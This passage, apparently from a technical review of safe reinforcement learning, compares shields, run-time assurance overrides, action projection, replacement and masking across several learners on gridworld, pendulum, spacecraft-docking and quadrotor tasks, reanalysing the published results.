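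The shield also blocks actions that lead to dead ends, not only those that lead to traps. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some strategy still avoids every trap and reaches the goal with probability 1. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, although the shield does not steer it there.

Carr and colleagues applied the shield as an action mask. They could also give the learner the list of possible states as an extra input, which let them separate the effects of the restriction and the information behind it. In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent needed about 2,000 episodes to learn the task without the list and far fewer with it. But information could not replace the restriction, since an unshielded agent given its observation, the list and the set of allowed actions did much worse than a shielded agent given only its observation.

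### Violations with and without the shield

Carr and colleagues counted safety violations for REINFORCE during 5,000 training episodes and again after learning, and averaged the counts across the six tasks. In two versions, they began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes.

| Version | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
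| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The table's unit is unclear. Its caption calls the numbers violations per episode but adds that an agent can have at most one. The numbers are probably counts of episodes with a violation, in which case the unshielded agent broke the rule in 63% of its training episodes. The caption does not state how many episodes the last column covers, so the numbers in that column can be compared between versions but not converted to rates.

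To remove the shield gradually, Carr and colleagues applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. This let the agent experience penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still blocked many of those actions. Its reward stayed close to that of a permanently shielded agent. With sudden removal, all 1,867 violations occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%.

Even when the shield was removed suddenly, the agent committed fewer violations than one that never had a shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite with deep Q-learning in a two-player version of Snake. Their shield improved performance during learning, but in most experiments, once it was removed, the final policies behaved less safely than policies trained without one. This happened even when the agent was penalized for blocked actions.

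The timing may explain the difference. The REINFORCE agents kept training after the shield was removed, so they could learn from their mistakes, while the Snake agents lost their shield only after training. Because the tasks also differ, the two studies do not show whether losing a shield harms REINFORCE less than deep Q-learning.

### Results for the other four learners

Carr and colleagues report that their findings for REINFORCE generally hold for the other learners. An earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, states more directly that shielding is more effective for some learners than for others. In its example, Intercept, every learner benefited from the shield, but DQN and double DQN struggled to reach the best policy even with it. The shield's measured performance cost was therefore negative for these two learners as well.

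For the other tasks, the paper shows these four learners' results only as curves. In the earlier version, each plot's scale covers both shielded and unshielded training, so its range limits how large the shield's effect could have been. The table lists the lowest and highest values marked on each scale, though curves can extend slightly beyond them.

| Task | Best return | DQN | Double DQN | PPO | SAC |
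|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Evade | 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Rocks | 20 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 10 |
| Intercept | almost 1,000 | −500 to 1,000 | −500 to 1,000 | −500 to 1,000 | −500 to 1,000 |
| Avoid | 991 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 500 | −500 to 500 | −400 to −100 |
| Obstacle | almost 1,000 | −1,000 to 0 | −1,000 to 1,000 | −1,000 to 1,000 | −1,000 to 500 |

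In Evade, all four learners stayed far below the best return with and without the shield, so the shield cannot have helped any of them much. In Avoid, SAC's average return apparently never rose above zero, even with the shield. The learners' ranking also changes between tasks. DQN seems to have done better than PPO in Refuel but much worse in Obstacle. The result from Intercept is therefore weak evidence that shields suit value-based learners less well in general.

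Carr and colleagues suggest that DQN and double DQN may have had too little data to use the list of possible states. They could have tested this conjecture by training both for longer.

The learners' settings offer other explanations. Carr and colleagues mostly used the default settings of a software library and did not tune them for each learner and task. The learning rate was 0.03 for every learner, at least 30 times higher than in the dynamic shielding study described below. PPO had two hidden layers and SAC had a larger network with memory, while DQN and double DQN had a single hidden layer of 100 units. The appendix lists no activation function for that layer. If there was none, the network could represent only linear functions of its inputs, which would be a severe handicap with or without a shield.

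### Why the shield helped in Obstacle but hardly in Evade

In Obstacle, an agent loses 1,000 points for hitting a trap and gains 1,000 for reaching the exit. Without the shield, an agent that moves at random ends with a very negative reward 95% of the time, after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it cannot hit a trap, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore receives the exit reward often from the start, while the unshielded learner rarely does.

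DQN's value estimates in Obstacle show how uncertainty about position can mislead an unshielded learner. In one situation, the agent could be in either of two columns of the grid. DQN estimated that moving south was worth 784, more than any other action, but the estimate was −456 if the agent was in the second column. The agent moved south twice and hit a trap. The shield blocks such a move because it is unsafe from one of the possible positions.

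In Evade, the shield often blocks nothing. When it does block a move, the agent can usually make another that is just as good, or scan the grid to find out where the other robot is. Even without a shield, the moves it would block seldom cause a collision. The shield raises a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%, but most episodes still end without a reward.

The shield reduced performance in Refuel when episodes were very short. With a limit of 13 steps, an unshielded rover could risk running out of energy and often reached the goal in time. The shielded rover had to turn back to recharge and never reached it. The disadvantage shrank as Carr and colleagues allowed longer episodes, so the same safety rule can produce a large constraint gap under one time limit and almost none under another.

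When Carr and colleagues let REINFORCE observe the full state, it quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Much of the shield's benefit therefore came from making up for what the agent could not see.

### Counting steps or episodes

Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes and the other learners for 100,000 steps. A shield lengthens episodes by preventing crashes, so it gives REINFORCE more training steps and the other learners fewer episodes. The table shows what each training budget provides in Obstacle if the agent moves at random, as it roughly does early in training. It assumes that an unshielded agent reaches the exit in 5% of episodes and a shielded agent in all of them.

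| Training budget | | Without shield | With shield | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 episodes | Steps | 60,000 | 235,000 | 3.9 |
| | Exits reached | 250 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 steps | Episodes | 8,333 | 2,128 | 0.26 |
| | Exits reached | 417 | 2,128 | 5.1 |

The shield multiplies the number of successes by 20 when the budget is set in episodes, but by only 5 when it is set in steps. REINFORCE received 175,000 more steps of experience with the shield than without it, while PPO, SAC and the two DQN learners received no extra steps. If the shield appears to help REINFORCE most, some of that advantage may come from the extra experience. The difference in experience will change during training, as unshielded agents learn to survive longer and shielded agents find shorter routes.

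A benefit measured in episodes can even disappear when measured in steps. Suppose that, at these episode lengths, a learner needs 4,000 episodes to master the maze without a shield and 1,000 with it. The shield cuts the number of episodes to a quarter but barely changes the number of steps, which is 48,000 without the shield and 47,000 with it.

The budgets also make it hard to compare learners in Evade, where an episode can last 350 steps. A shielded random agent that succeeds 8% of the time would reach the goal about 400 times in 5,000 episodes. But in 100,000 steps it would complete only about 290 full-length episodes and reach the goal about 23 times. This difference could explain much of why the four learners with a step budget had low returns.

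Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) observed the effect of the unit in their experiments in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. A dynamic shield builds a model of the task from the agent's experience and updates it during training. It treats similar histories as the same state, so it can block a dangerous action before the agent has tried it, but it may also block a harmless one. It allows actions it has no evidence about.

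Waga and colleagues tested the shield on seven tasks, with a fixed number of steps and 30 runs per version. Per episode, the shielded agents usually learned about as fast as the unshielded ones, and faster in two tasks, controlling a water tank and driving a taxi. Per step, the shielded agents learned more slowly in two others, a gridworld and a walk along a sidewalk. Waga and colleagues attribute this to longer episodes, since an agent that fails less often completes fewer episodes in the same number of steps. They also plotted reward against the number of episodes with a violation, and by that measure the shielded agents improved faster in all seven tasks.

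It makes sense to measure a training budget in steps if training time is limited, and in violations if each crash destroys a robot. Under a step budget, the shield's effect varied by task. In a car-racing task, the average reward rose from 376 to 622 with the shield, although results varied widely between runs. In the gridworld, it fell from 0.37 to 0.07, which Waga and colleagues think happened because the shield blocked useful exploration.

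In their results, a difference between tasks could also be mistaken for a difference between learners. They used DQN for a self-driving car task and PPO for the other six. The shield reduced the number of episodes with violations by 12% for DQN and by 20% to almost 100% for PPO. But they didn't run both learners on any task, so the smaller reduction for DQN may be due to the driving task instead of the learner.

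### Recent shielding studies

Several recent shielding studies use a single learner. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-learning, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues shielded only PPO. In most of their tasks, PPO converged slightly more slowly with the shield, and much more slowly in one, Bridge Crossing. They suggest the tasks' strict safety limits may be the reason. A shield can therefore speed up learning in a maze of traps but slow it down in other tasks, even for the same learner.

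Comparing several learners is harder when the shield itself changes during training. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) designed such a shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. It works with any learner, and they describe a version for DQN in detail. The shield starts with a set of states in which the agent can very probably stay safe, and enlarges that set using data from the learner's exploration.

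A learner that explores more widely could therefore end up with a more permissive shield, so two learners that start with the same shield might soon face different constraints. To avoid this, an experimenter could save the sequence of shields from one learner's training and use it, on the same schedule, to train the other.

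## Run-time safety overrides in 880 pendulum and spacecraft agents

The gridworld shield worked as a mask, so the agents never proposed an unsafe move. When actions are continuous, such as a spacecraft's thrust, an engineer also has to decide how to change an unsafe action and which action the learner should record. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested these choices in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained PPO and SAC with run-time assurance, the aerospace term for a mechanism that monitors a controller and overrides it when necessary. The study covered 880 agents, ten with different random seeds for each of the 88 combinations of task, learner, override and training method.

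In the pendulum task, the agent must keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright for 200 steps. The highest possible return is 1,000, and an episode ends when the pendulum passes the limit. In the docking task, which has two- and three-dimensional versions, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from its target. It has 1,000 steps to come within 20 meters at no more than 0.2 meters a second, and arriving faster counts as a crash. A safety rule also sets a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 meters a second at 100 meters to 0.24 at 20 meters.

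### Backup controllers and minimal corrections

A simplex override is a form of action replacement. It switches to a backup controller when the proposed action would take the system out of its safe set. The backup controller is safe but usually worse at the task. An active set-invariance filter uses action projection, making the smallest correction to the proposed action that keeps the system safe.

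The filter also starts to act earlier, because its constraint limits how fast the system may approach the boundary of the safe set and tightens as the system gets closer, whereas a simplex override acts only at the last moment.

Both types of override need a way to recognize danger, which can be explicit or implicit. An explicit override checks a safe set that engineers defined in advance as a list of inequalities. An implicit override simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over, and intervenes if the simulation breaks a safety rule. Hamilton and colleagues used all four combinations for docking but only the implicit simplex design for the pendulum.

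They trained the agents in five ways:

| Training | Override in training | Recorded action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | proposed | none |
| Violation penalty | no | proposed | for breaking a safety rule |
| Override | yes | proposed | none |
| Override and penalty | yes | proposed | for each intervention |
| Corrected action | yes | executed | none |

After training, each agent completed 100 test episodes with the override on and 100 with it off. The pendulum experiments left out the violation penalty.

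### Training on the corrected action

The clearest difference between PPO and SAC came from training on corrected actions. The table shows average pendulum returns with the override off.

| Training | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 987.3 | 982.9 |
| Override | 987.6 | 982.8 |
| Override and penalty | 987.8 | 984.1 |
| Corrected action | 306.8 | 984.5 |

Training on corrected actions lowered PPO's return by 681 points and raised SAC's by 2. These PPO agents kept the pendulum up for an average of only 65 of the 200 steps. Turning the override back on raised their return to 851, still 137 points below the baseline agents' return with the override on. But when PPO trained with the same override and recorded its own proposed actions instead, it did as well as the baseline. The loss therefore came from recording the corrected actions, not from the safety constraint.

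PPO assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) explains that on-policy learners discard old data after each update because data from any other policy bias the gradient. Actions chosen by a backup controller also bias the gradient, even when they are recent.

The correct update follows from the probability of a whole episode, which *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) breaks into factors. Besides the probability of the starting state, each step contributes three: the probability that the policy proposes an action, that the filter responds by executing a particular action, and that the environment moves to a particular next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on its parameters, so

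∇ log P(episode) = Σ ∇ log π(proposed action | s)

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) uses the same argument to prove that the gradient estimate remains unbiased when a controller corrects the policy's actions. The executed action affects the reward and the next state, but the gradient formula does not include the probability of that action under the policy.

For example, suppose that in some state a policy draws torques from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, but the override always executes −5. The gradient of the executed action's log probability with respect to the mean is (−5 − 4)/1² = −9. For the policy's own samples, this gradient averages zero, so an error that raises every advantage estimate by the same amount cancels out. Here the error doesn't cancel, because the gradient is −9 every time. The update moves the mean toward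 −5 if the advantage estimate is positive and further above 4 if it is negative. The override then executes −5 again, so the mistake never shows up in the data.

The docking results fit this explanation. In two-dimensional docking with the explicit simplex override, PPO agents trained on corrected actions triggered the override on practically every step. Thruster commands can range only from −1 to 1, but these agents' average correction was 12.8, compared with 0.94 for PPO agents trained on proposed actions. PPO's policy network had a linear output, which lets proposals drift far outside that range, while SAC's output was bounded. Part of the difference between the two algorithms may therefore come from their networks.

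SAC can learn from executed actions because its critic estimates the value of an action regardless of what chose it. A record of the torque −5 and its result accurately describes that torque's effect, and the actor can use the critic's estimates to improve its proposals. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues likewise write that on-policy learners must store the proposed action, while off-policy learners may treat the filter as an expert and store the safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), PPO stores both actions, and an additional loss brings its proposals closer to what the filter allows.

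PPO's failure with corrected actions is the study's most reliable result, because these agents also never docked without the override in any of the eight docking conditions. The evidence that SAC tolerates corrected actions comes only from the pendulum, because SAC hardly ever docked with any training method.

### PPO's docking success without the override

For docking, the success rate is more informative than the return because the test returns include safety penalties. The table shows how often PPO docked successfully in the two-dimensional task with the override off.

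| Training | Explicit simplex | Implicit simplex | Explicit filter | Implicit filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47% | 27% | 37% | 20% |
| Violation penalty | 68% | 93% | 69% | 76% |
| Override | 83% | 34% | 23% | 19% |
| Override and penalty | 89% | 46% | 80% | 77% |
| Corrected action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In three of the four columns, a violation penalty helped more than training with an override, but the explicit simplex results suggest the opposite. The baseline and violation-penalty agents trained without any override, so the four results in each of those rows come from repeating the same experiment with ten agents. Even so, the baseline's success rate ranged from 20% to 47%. Averaged over the four columns, success was 33% for the baseline, 40% with the override, 76% with the violation penalty, and 73% with the override and a penalty, so most of the improvement came from the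 penalties.

In three dimensions, the override helped more consistently. Baseline agents docked in 23% to 28% of tests, and training with an override raised the rate to between 44% and 55% for three of the four designs. Adding a penalty for interventions raised the rate to between 89% and 93%, although agents trained with a violation penalty and no override docked in 79% to 89% of tests.

In the three-dimensional docking task, agents trained with the fourth design, the implicit filter, never docked without it. When active, the filter intervened on almost every step, and agents from three training methods had identical average returns. The filter alone was evidently flying the spacecraft, so the agents' failure to dock without it came from the override, not from PPO.

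These results support the conclusion by Hamilton and colleagues that a well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration, at least for PPO. The evidence is weaker for their recommendation of the explicit simplex override, which they argue leaves the agent more room to explore because it intervenes late. It had the best results among agents trained with an override, but in three dimensions it led the next-best design by only about 1 percentage point.

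### Learned dependence on the override

An agent that trains with an override may come to depend on it. The next table compares PPO's success in two-dimensional docking with the override on and off, for baseline agents and for agents that trained with the override but no penalty.

| Override | Baseline, on | Baseline, off | Trained with override, on | Trained with override, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
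| Explicit simplex | 60% | 47% | 85% | 83% |
| Implicit simplex | 73% | 27% | 92% | 34% |
| Explicit filter | 61% | 37% | 96% | 23% |
| Implicit filter | 49% | 20% | 96% | 19% |

Agents depended most on the two filters. The explicit filter corrected 288 of the 327 steps in an average episode, which suggests that the agents kept thrusting toward the target and relied on the filter to control their speed. Training did not discourage this, because moderate and excessive proposed thrusts could lead to the same executed action and reward. Without the filter, the agents broke a safety rule on 127 of 137 steps.

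An agent's success rate can drop when the override is turned off even if the agent has not learned to depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues use the implicit simplex override to illustrate dependence, but it also raised the success rate of baseline agents, which had never trained with it, from 27% to 73%. Agents that had trained with it did no worse than the baseline when it was off. Most of the drop in their success rate therefore reflects how much this override helps any agent.

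Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence on the safety override varies by chance with the random seed, citing the large standard deviations of their results. For success rates, large standard deviations don't support this conclusion, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average. A success rate of 34% gives a standard deviation of 0.47 whether all ten agents succeed about a third of the time or a few nearly always succeed and the rest nearly always fail.

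The repeated baselines are better evidence that the seed matters. Each success rate comes from 1,000 tests, so luck in the tests would typically change it by only about 1.5 percentage points. The range from 20% to 47% must therefore come from differences between the trained agents.

Penalizing agents for each intervention often makes them less dependent on the override. The penalty raised success with the override off from 23% to 80% for the explicit filter and from 19% to 77% for the implicit filter. But even with the penalty, success with the implicit simplex override fell from 73% to 46% when it was turned off. The penalty was only 0.001 per intervention, compared with at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. The effect of the penalty's size was left to future work.

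Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues have since tested this with PPO on their simulated drone, where the maximum score is 250:

| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A large enough penalty removed the difference in average score, but the filter was still necessary because all the agents broke some constraints without it.

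*CBF-RL* provides another independent test with PPO, on a navigation task with obstacles. Agents trained with only a filter reached the goal in 98.8% of tests with the filter and 38.7% without it. Without the filter, they did worse than agents trained with neither a filter nor a safety reward, which succeeded in 51.4% of tests. Adding a reward for safe proposals to the filter during training raised success without the filter to 92.7%. Agents trained with the reward alone succeeded in 91.9% of tests, so the reward again accounted for most of the improvement.

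A policy's dependence on the override need not matter if the override stays on after training, as it does in *Turning Safety into Competence*. In *FAITH*, PPO's return fell when the policy did not train through the filter, because it had not adapted to the filter. *CBF-RL* aims to remove the filter because humanoid robots have limited computing power and noisy sensors.

### Whether on-policy learners benefit more

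Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with an override, and suggest that this may be true of on-policy learners in general. They argue that PPO relies heavily on its current policy, so guidance toward safe and successful behavior helps it learn. SAC places extra value on unexplored actions, but the override prevents it from trying the unsafe ones.

The final scores cannot be used to test this idea. On the pendulum, both baselines came within 2% of the maximum return, so neither learner had much to gain. In docking, SAC succeeded in at most 4% of tests with the override off, whether or not it had trained with one. Its success rate therefore had little room to fall, and is weak evidence of how an override would affect a competent SAC agent.

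SAC probably failed partly because the designers of the docking tasks chose the reward values for PPO, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge. The published settings suggest another reason, since they list a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, at the output of SAC's critic. If the list is accurate, the critic could not represent negative values, even though the agent loses 1 point for crashing, leaving the permitted area or running out of time. This would matter less on the pendulum, where most rewards are positive.

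Another problem with the pendulum comparison is that PPO and SAC used different discount factors. PPO's was 0, which counts only immediate rewards, while SAC's was 0.99, which also counts later ones. An override in this task helps partly by keeping the episode going, which has no value when the discount factor is 0. PPO also trained for 400,000 steps and SAC for only 16,000.

Theory does not predict a general advantage for on-policy learners either. The proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter need not lower final performance applies to on-policy and off-policy learners alike. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that an override can help PPO learn if PPO records its proposed actions. It is unknown whether an override helps PPO more than it helps a well-tuned SAC.

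### Later spacecraft experiments

Members of the same group have continued to use PPO with overrides. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues trained agents to fly around a spacecraft and inspect its surface (*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, 2024). The override enforced limits on position, speed, orientation, temperature and power, and PPO always recorded the agent's proposed action. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested learned controllers with an override on real drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft (*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, 2024).

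In the simulated inspection task, the override helped most at the start of training. It prevented crashes and other early failures, so the agents inspected almost the whole target while those without an override inspected very little. After 5 million steps, agents in both groups completed the task.

| Final result | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.15 | 2.02 |
| Fuel use, as change in velocity | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
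| Time to finish | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Steps with a safety violation | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The extra fuel accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.13-point difference in reward. Some of it may have been needed to obey the safety rules, but some may have been used because the agents learned to rely on interventions, which carried no penalty. Each agent was tested only in the configuration in which it had trained, so the results cannot separate these two causes.

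## Replacement, projection and masking compared across five learners

The spacecraft study compared only two learners, and one of them hardly ever docked. Krasowski and colleagues tested more learners and more mechanisms on easier tasks. Their 2022 benchmark, revised in 2023, combines replacement, projection and masking with TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one that chooses from a continuous range of actions and one that, like DQN, chooses from a fixed list.

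In the first task, the agent applies torque to keep a pendulum upright. In the second, it controls the thrust and rotation of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and must keep it hovering at a target point despite random disturbances. Each agent trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the quadrotor, with ten random seeds per version.

All three mechanisms used the same set of safe states. Replacement used either a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Replacement and projection were each tested with four ways of recording an override: the proposed action, the executed action, the proposed action with a penalty, or both the executed action and the penalized proposed action. Every shielded agent stayed safe in training and testing.

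### How each mechanism changes the executed actions

Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, but only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe. A policy makes 30% of its proposals between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other 70% above 0.5.

| Mechanism | What the system executes |
|---|---|
| Projection | exactly 0.5 in 70% of steps |
| Random replacement | in 70% of steps, any value from −0.5 to 0.5 with equal probability |
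| Backup controller | in 70% of steps, whatever the backup controller chooses in that state |
| Mask | half of each proposed value, so always between 0.15 and 0.5 |

The mask in the last row is the one that Krasowski and colleagues proposed for continuous actions. It stretches or shrinks the whole action range to fit the safe range:

executed action = min_safe + (a − min) × (max_safe − min_safe) / (max − min)

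Here, a is the proposed action, min and max are the ends of the full range, and min_safe and max_safe are the ends of the safe range.

With random replacement, 35% of the executed actions in the example are negative, although the policy never proposes a negative action, so the learner explores actions it would not have tried. Projection instead repeats the boundary action. It also tends to leave the system near the edge of the safe states, where fewer actions are safe at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the safe action set can become very small. Small numerical errors sometimes made the projection impossible to compute, so the team needed a fallback.

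Masking avoids the mismatch between proposed and executed actions that can distort on-policy learning, because it only changes the scale on which the policy acts.

### The average results

Quadrotor scores run from about −1 to 0, and higher is better. The published reward formula gives values between 0 and 1, so the reported scores appear to have 1 subtracted. When the learners recorded proposed actions, random replacement did better on average during training than projection or masking. In tests after training, the five learners averaged −0.18 with random replacement and −0.24 with projection.

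Random replacement also intervened on fewer test steps than projection, 8% compared with 37%. Krasowski and colleagues observe that low intervention rates often coincide with high rewards. Their rate for masking can't be compared with these figures because it measures how much the safe action set shrinks, not a share of steps.

A constant penalty for interventions improved the average test scores to −0.16 for replacement and −0.21 for projection, and lowered the intervention rates to 6% and 24%, respectively. In training, both mechanisms with a penalty outperformed the average unshielded learner. On the pendulum, most versions performed almost equally well.

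### Measured cost by learner

The averages hide large differences between learners. The next table shows each unshielded learner's quadrotor score, followed by the drop in score under random replacement and projection with three ways to record an override. A negative value means the shielded agent scored higher.

| Learner | Score without shield | Replacement, proposed | Replacement, executed | Replacement, penalty | Projection, proposed | Projection, executed | Projection, penalty |
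|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.47 | −0.43 | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.42 | −0.53 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.72 | −0.69 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.68 |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| DQN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The unshielded scores of the three continuous learners are suspicious, which casts doubt on the enormous benefits the shield seems to bring them. Unshielded TD3 converged faster in training than any other unshielded learner, yet in testing it scored −0.90 and violated the safety rule 95% of the time. PPO and SAC failed in almost the same way, with violation rates of 94% and 96%. Three different algorithms are unlikely to fail so similarly by chance, so the cause may be something they shared, such as a difference between the training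 and test set-ups.

Comparisons within a row are more reliable, because the unshielded score is the same in every column and cancels out. They show that the best mechanism depends on the learner. With proposed actions, random replacement beat projection for discrete PPO, TD3, SAC and DQN, but for continuous PPO projection did better, scoring −0.31 against −0.39 for random replacement.

Masking changed the order again. It was the best mechanism for TD3, which scored −0.16 with a mask, compared with −0.19 with random replacement and −0.25 with projection. It was the worst for DQN, which scored −0.15, and for continuous PPO, which scored −0.43. Discrete PPO scored −0.25, between its scores for the other two mechanisms. Some of these differences are small, and for TD3 the gap between masking and replacement is no larger than the standard deviation of either score.

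The masked DQN and discrete PPO agents come close to the comparison that the masking experiments lacked. Both worked on the same task, and DQN applied the mask when computing its update target as well as when choosing actions. Masking lowered DQN's score by 0.08 and discrete PPO's by 0.14. But the standard deviation of each masked score was about 0.15, so the difference of 0.06 is weak evidence that masking suits Q-learning better.

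The safety requirement itself can explain little of discrete PPO's performance loss. The unshielded PPO agents scored −0.11 in testing without any violations, so agents could perform well while staying safe. The constraint gap must have been small unless the verifier rejected many harmless actions. Most of the 0.23 lost with projection and the 0.14 lost with masking is therefore probably learner shortfall.

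The continuous learners also fell short. DQN with random replacement scored −0.05, and its trained agents needed almost no interventions. If DQN's actions came from the same range that the continuous learners used, those learners could have followed the same policy. However, the best of them, SAC, scored −0.15.

### Which action to record

With replacement, recording executed actions lowered average performance. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. But in the quadrotor tests, the average loss came entirely from PPO. With random replacement, recording executed actions lowered discrete PPO's score from −0.13 to −0.42 and continuous PPO's from −0.39 to −0.43. TD3, SAC and DQN averaged −0.13 whichever action was recorded.

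With projection, the average again hides two opposite effects. In training, recording executed actions seemed to help on average. In testing, it raised the scores of TD3, SAC and DQN by 0.01 to 0.04 but lowered those of continuous PPO by 0.13 and discrete PPO by 0.10. Two of the five learners are versions of PPO, so PPO makes up 40% of every average. A benchmark with more off-policy learners could have led to a different conclusion about the same records.

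The choice of record changed the off-policy learners' scores by at most 0.04 with either mechanism. For PPO, the difference between the best and worst record was 0.13 to 0.31. PPO agents that recorded executed actions also relied heavily on the shield, which intervened on 68% to 86% of test steps.

The pendulum shows the same split between PPO and the other learners, but there projection lowered scores the most. With projection, recording executed actions instead of proposed ones lowered continuous PPO's score from −0.06 to −1.14 and discrete PPO's from −0.15 to −0.52. TD3, SAC and DQN scored −0.07 or −0.08 in all six cases. With random replacement, the two PPO versions scored −0.13 and −0.09 when they recorded executed actions, so the size of the change to an action cannot fully explain the drop. Projection may do more harm here because the executed action is always the same boundary value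 in a given state, whereas random replacements vary.

These results support the advice to record executed actions only with off-policy learners, as did the pendulum results in the spacecraft study.

### Randomness and penalties

If random replacement helps by adding exploration, it should outperform a backup controller that always responds the same way. The quadrotor results mostly fit this prediction.

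| Learner | Random, no penalty | Backup, no penalty | Random, penalty | Backup, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Without a penalty, random replacement did better than the backup controller for three of these four learners. Adding the penalty narrowed the difference for all four, perhaps because learners that avoid interventions receive fewer replacement actions of either kind. The backup controller's actions may also have been worse for the task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which a backup controller outperformed random sampling.

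The benefit of a penalty also depended on the learner. Adding a penalty to projection raised discrete PPO's score from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut its intervention rate from 46% to 2%, but continuous PPO's score fell slightly, from −0.31 to −0.33. SAC gained only 0.01 with projection and nothing with random replacement, and its projection still intervened on 49% of steps. Krasowski and colleagues nevertheless recommend a penalty whenever possible, partly because a simple constant penalty was enough in their tasks. They warn that in other tasks it might need careful tuning or fail because the agent exploits the reward.

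Both tasks favor penalties because the agent has to stay near a target in the middle of the safe states, so avoiding interventions also brings it closer to its goal. In the navigation task by Markgraf and colleagues, where good routes pass close to obstacles, every penalty or added loss slightly reduced A2C's return, even at the best of four weights. A penalty that teaches the agent to keep away from danger can also discourage it from taking a good route.

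### Better masks for continuous actions

Unlike replacement and projection, the continuous mask required the safe action set to be a box with a separate range for each action, centered on the middle of the full action range. Where the true set had another shape, the mask had to exclude some safe actions. Its measured performance loss may therefore include a larger constraint gap as well as a shortfall in learning.

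Suppose a quadrotor is safe only if the thrusts of its two rotors differ by no more than 0.2. Both thrusts can rise or fall together by a large amount without breaking this limit. But a box gives each thrust its own range, and every combination within those ranges must be safe, including one thrust at its highest value and the other at its lowest. If the two ranges are the same, each thrust can vary by only 0.1 on either side of the midpoint, so the box excludes most of the useful actions.

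Stolz and colleagues removed this restriction in 2024 with masks for convex sets, which can follow such a diagonal shape. Besides the ray and distributional masks, they introduced a generator mask, which computes

executed action = c + Gβ

where c is the center of the safe set, each column of G is a direction in which the action can move, and the agent chooses the numbers in β, each between −1 and 1. In the rotor example, one column could raise both thrusts together by up to 1, while another raises one and lowers the other by up to 0.1. The agent can then use the full range of joint thrust without breaking the limit on the difference. If G simply scales each action separately, the result is the earlier box mask.

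The PPO experiments also included random replacement and used ten seeds per method. In Seeker, a point robot travels around an obstacle to a goal. The two quadrotor tasks involve hovering, and in Walker2D a two-legged robot walks with a limit on its total power. The table shows average test returns.

| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
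| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 234.9 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,941.8 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,443.6 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

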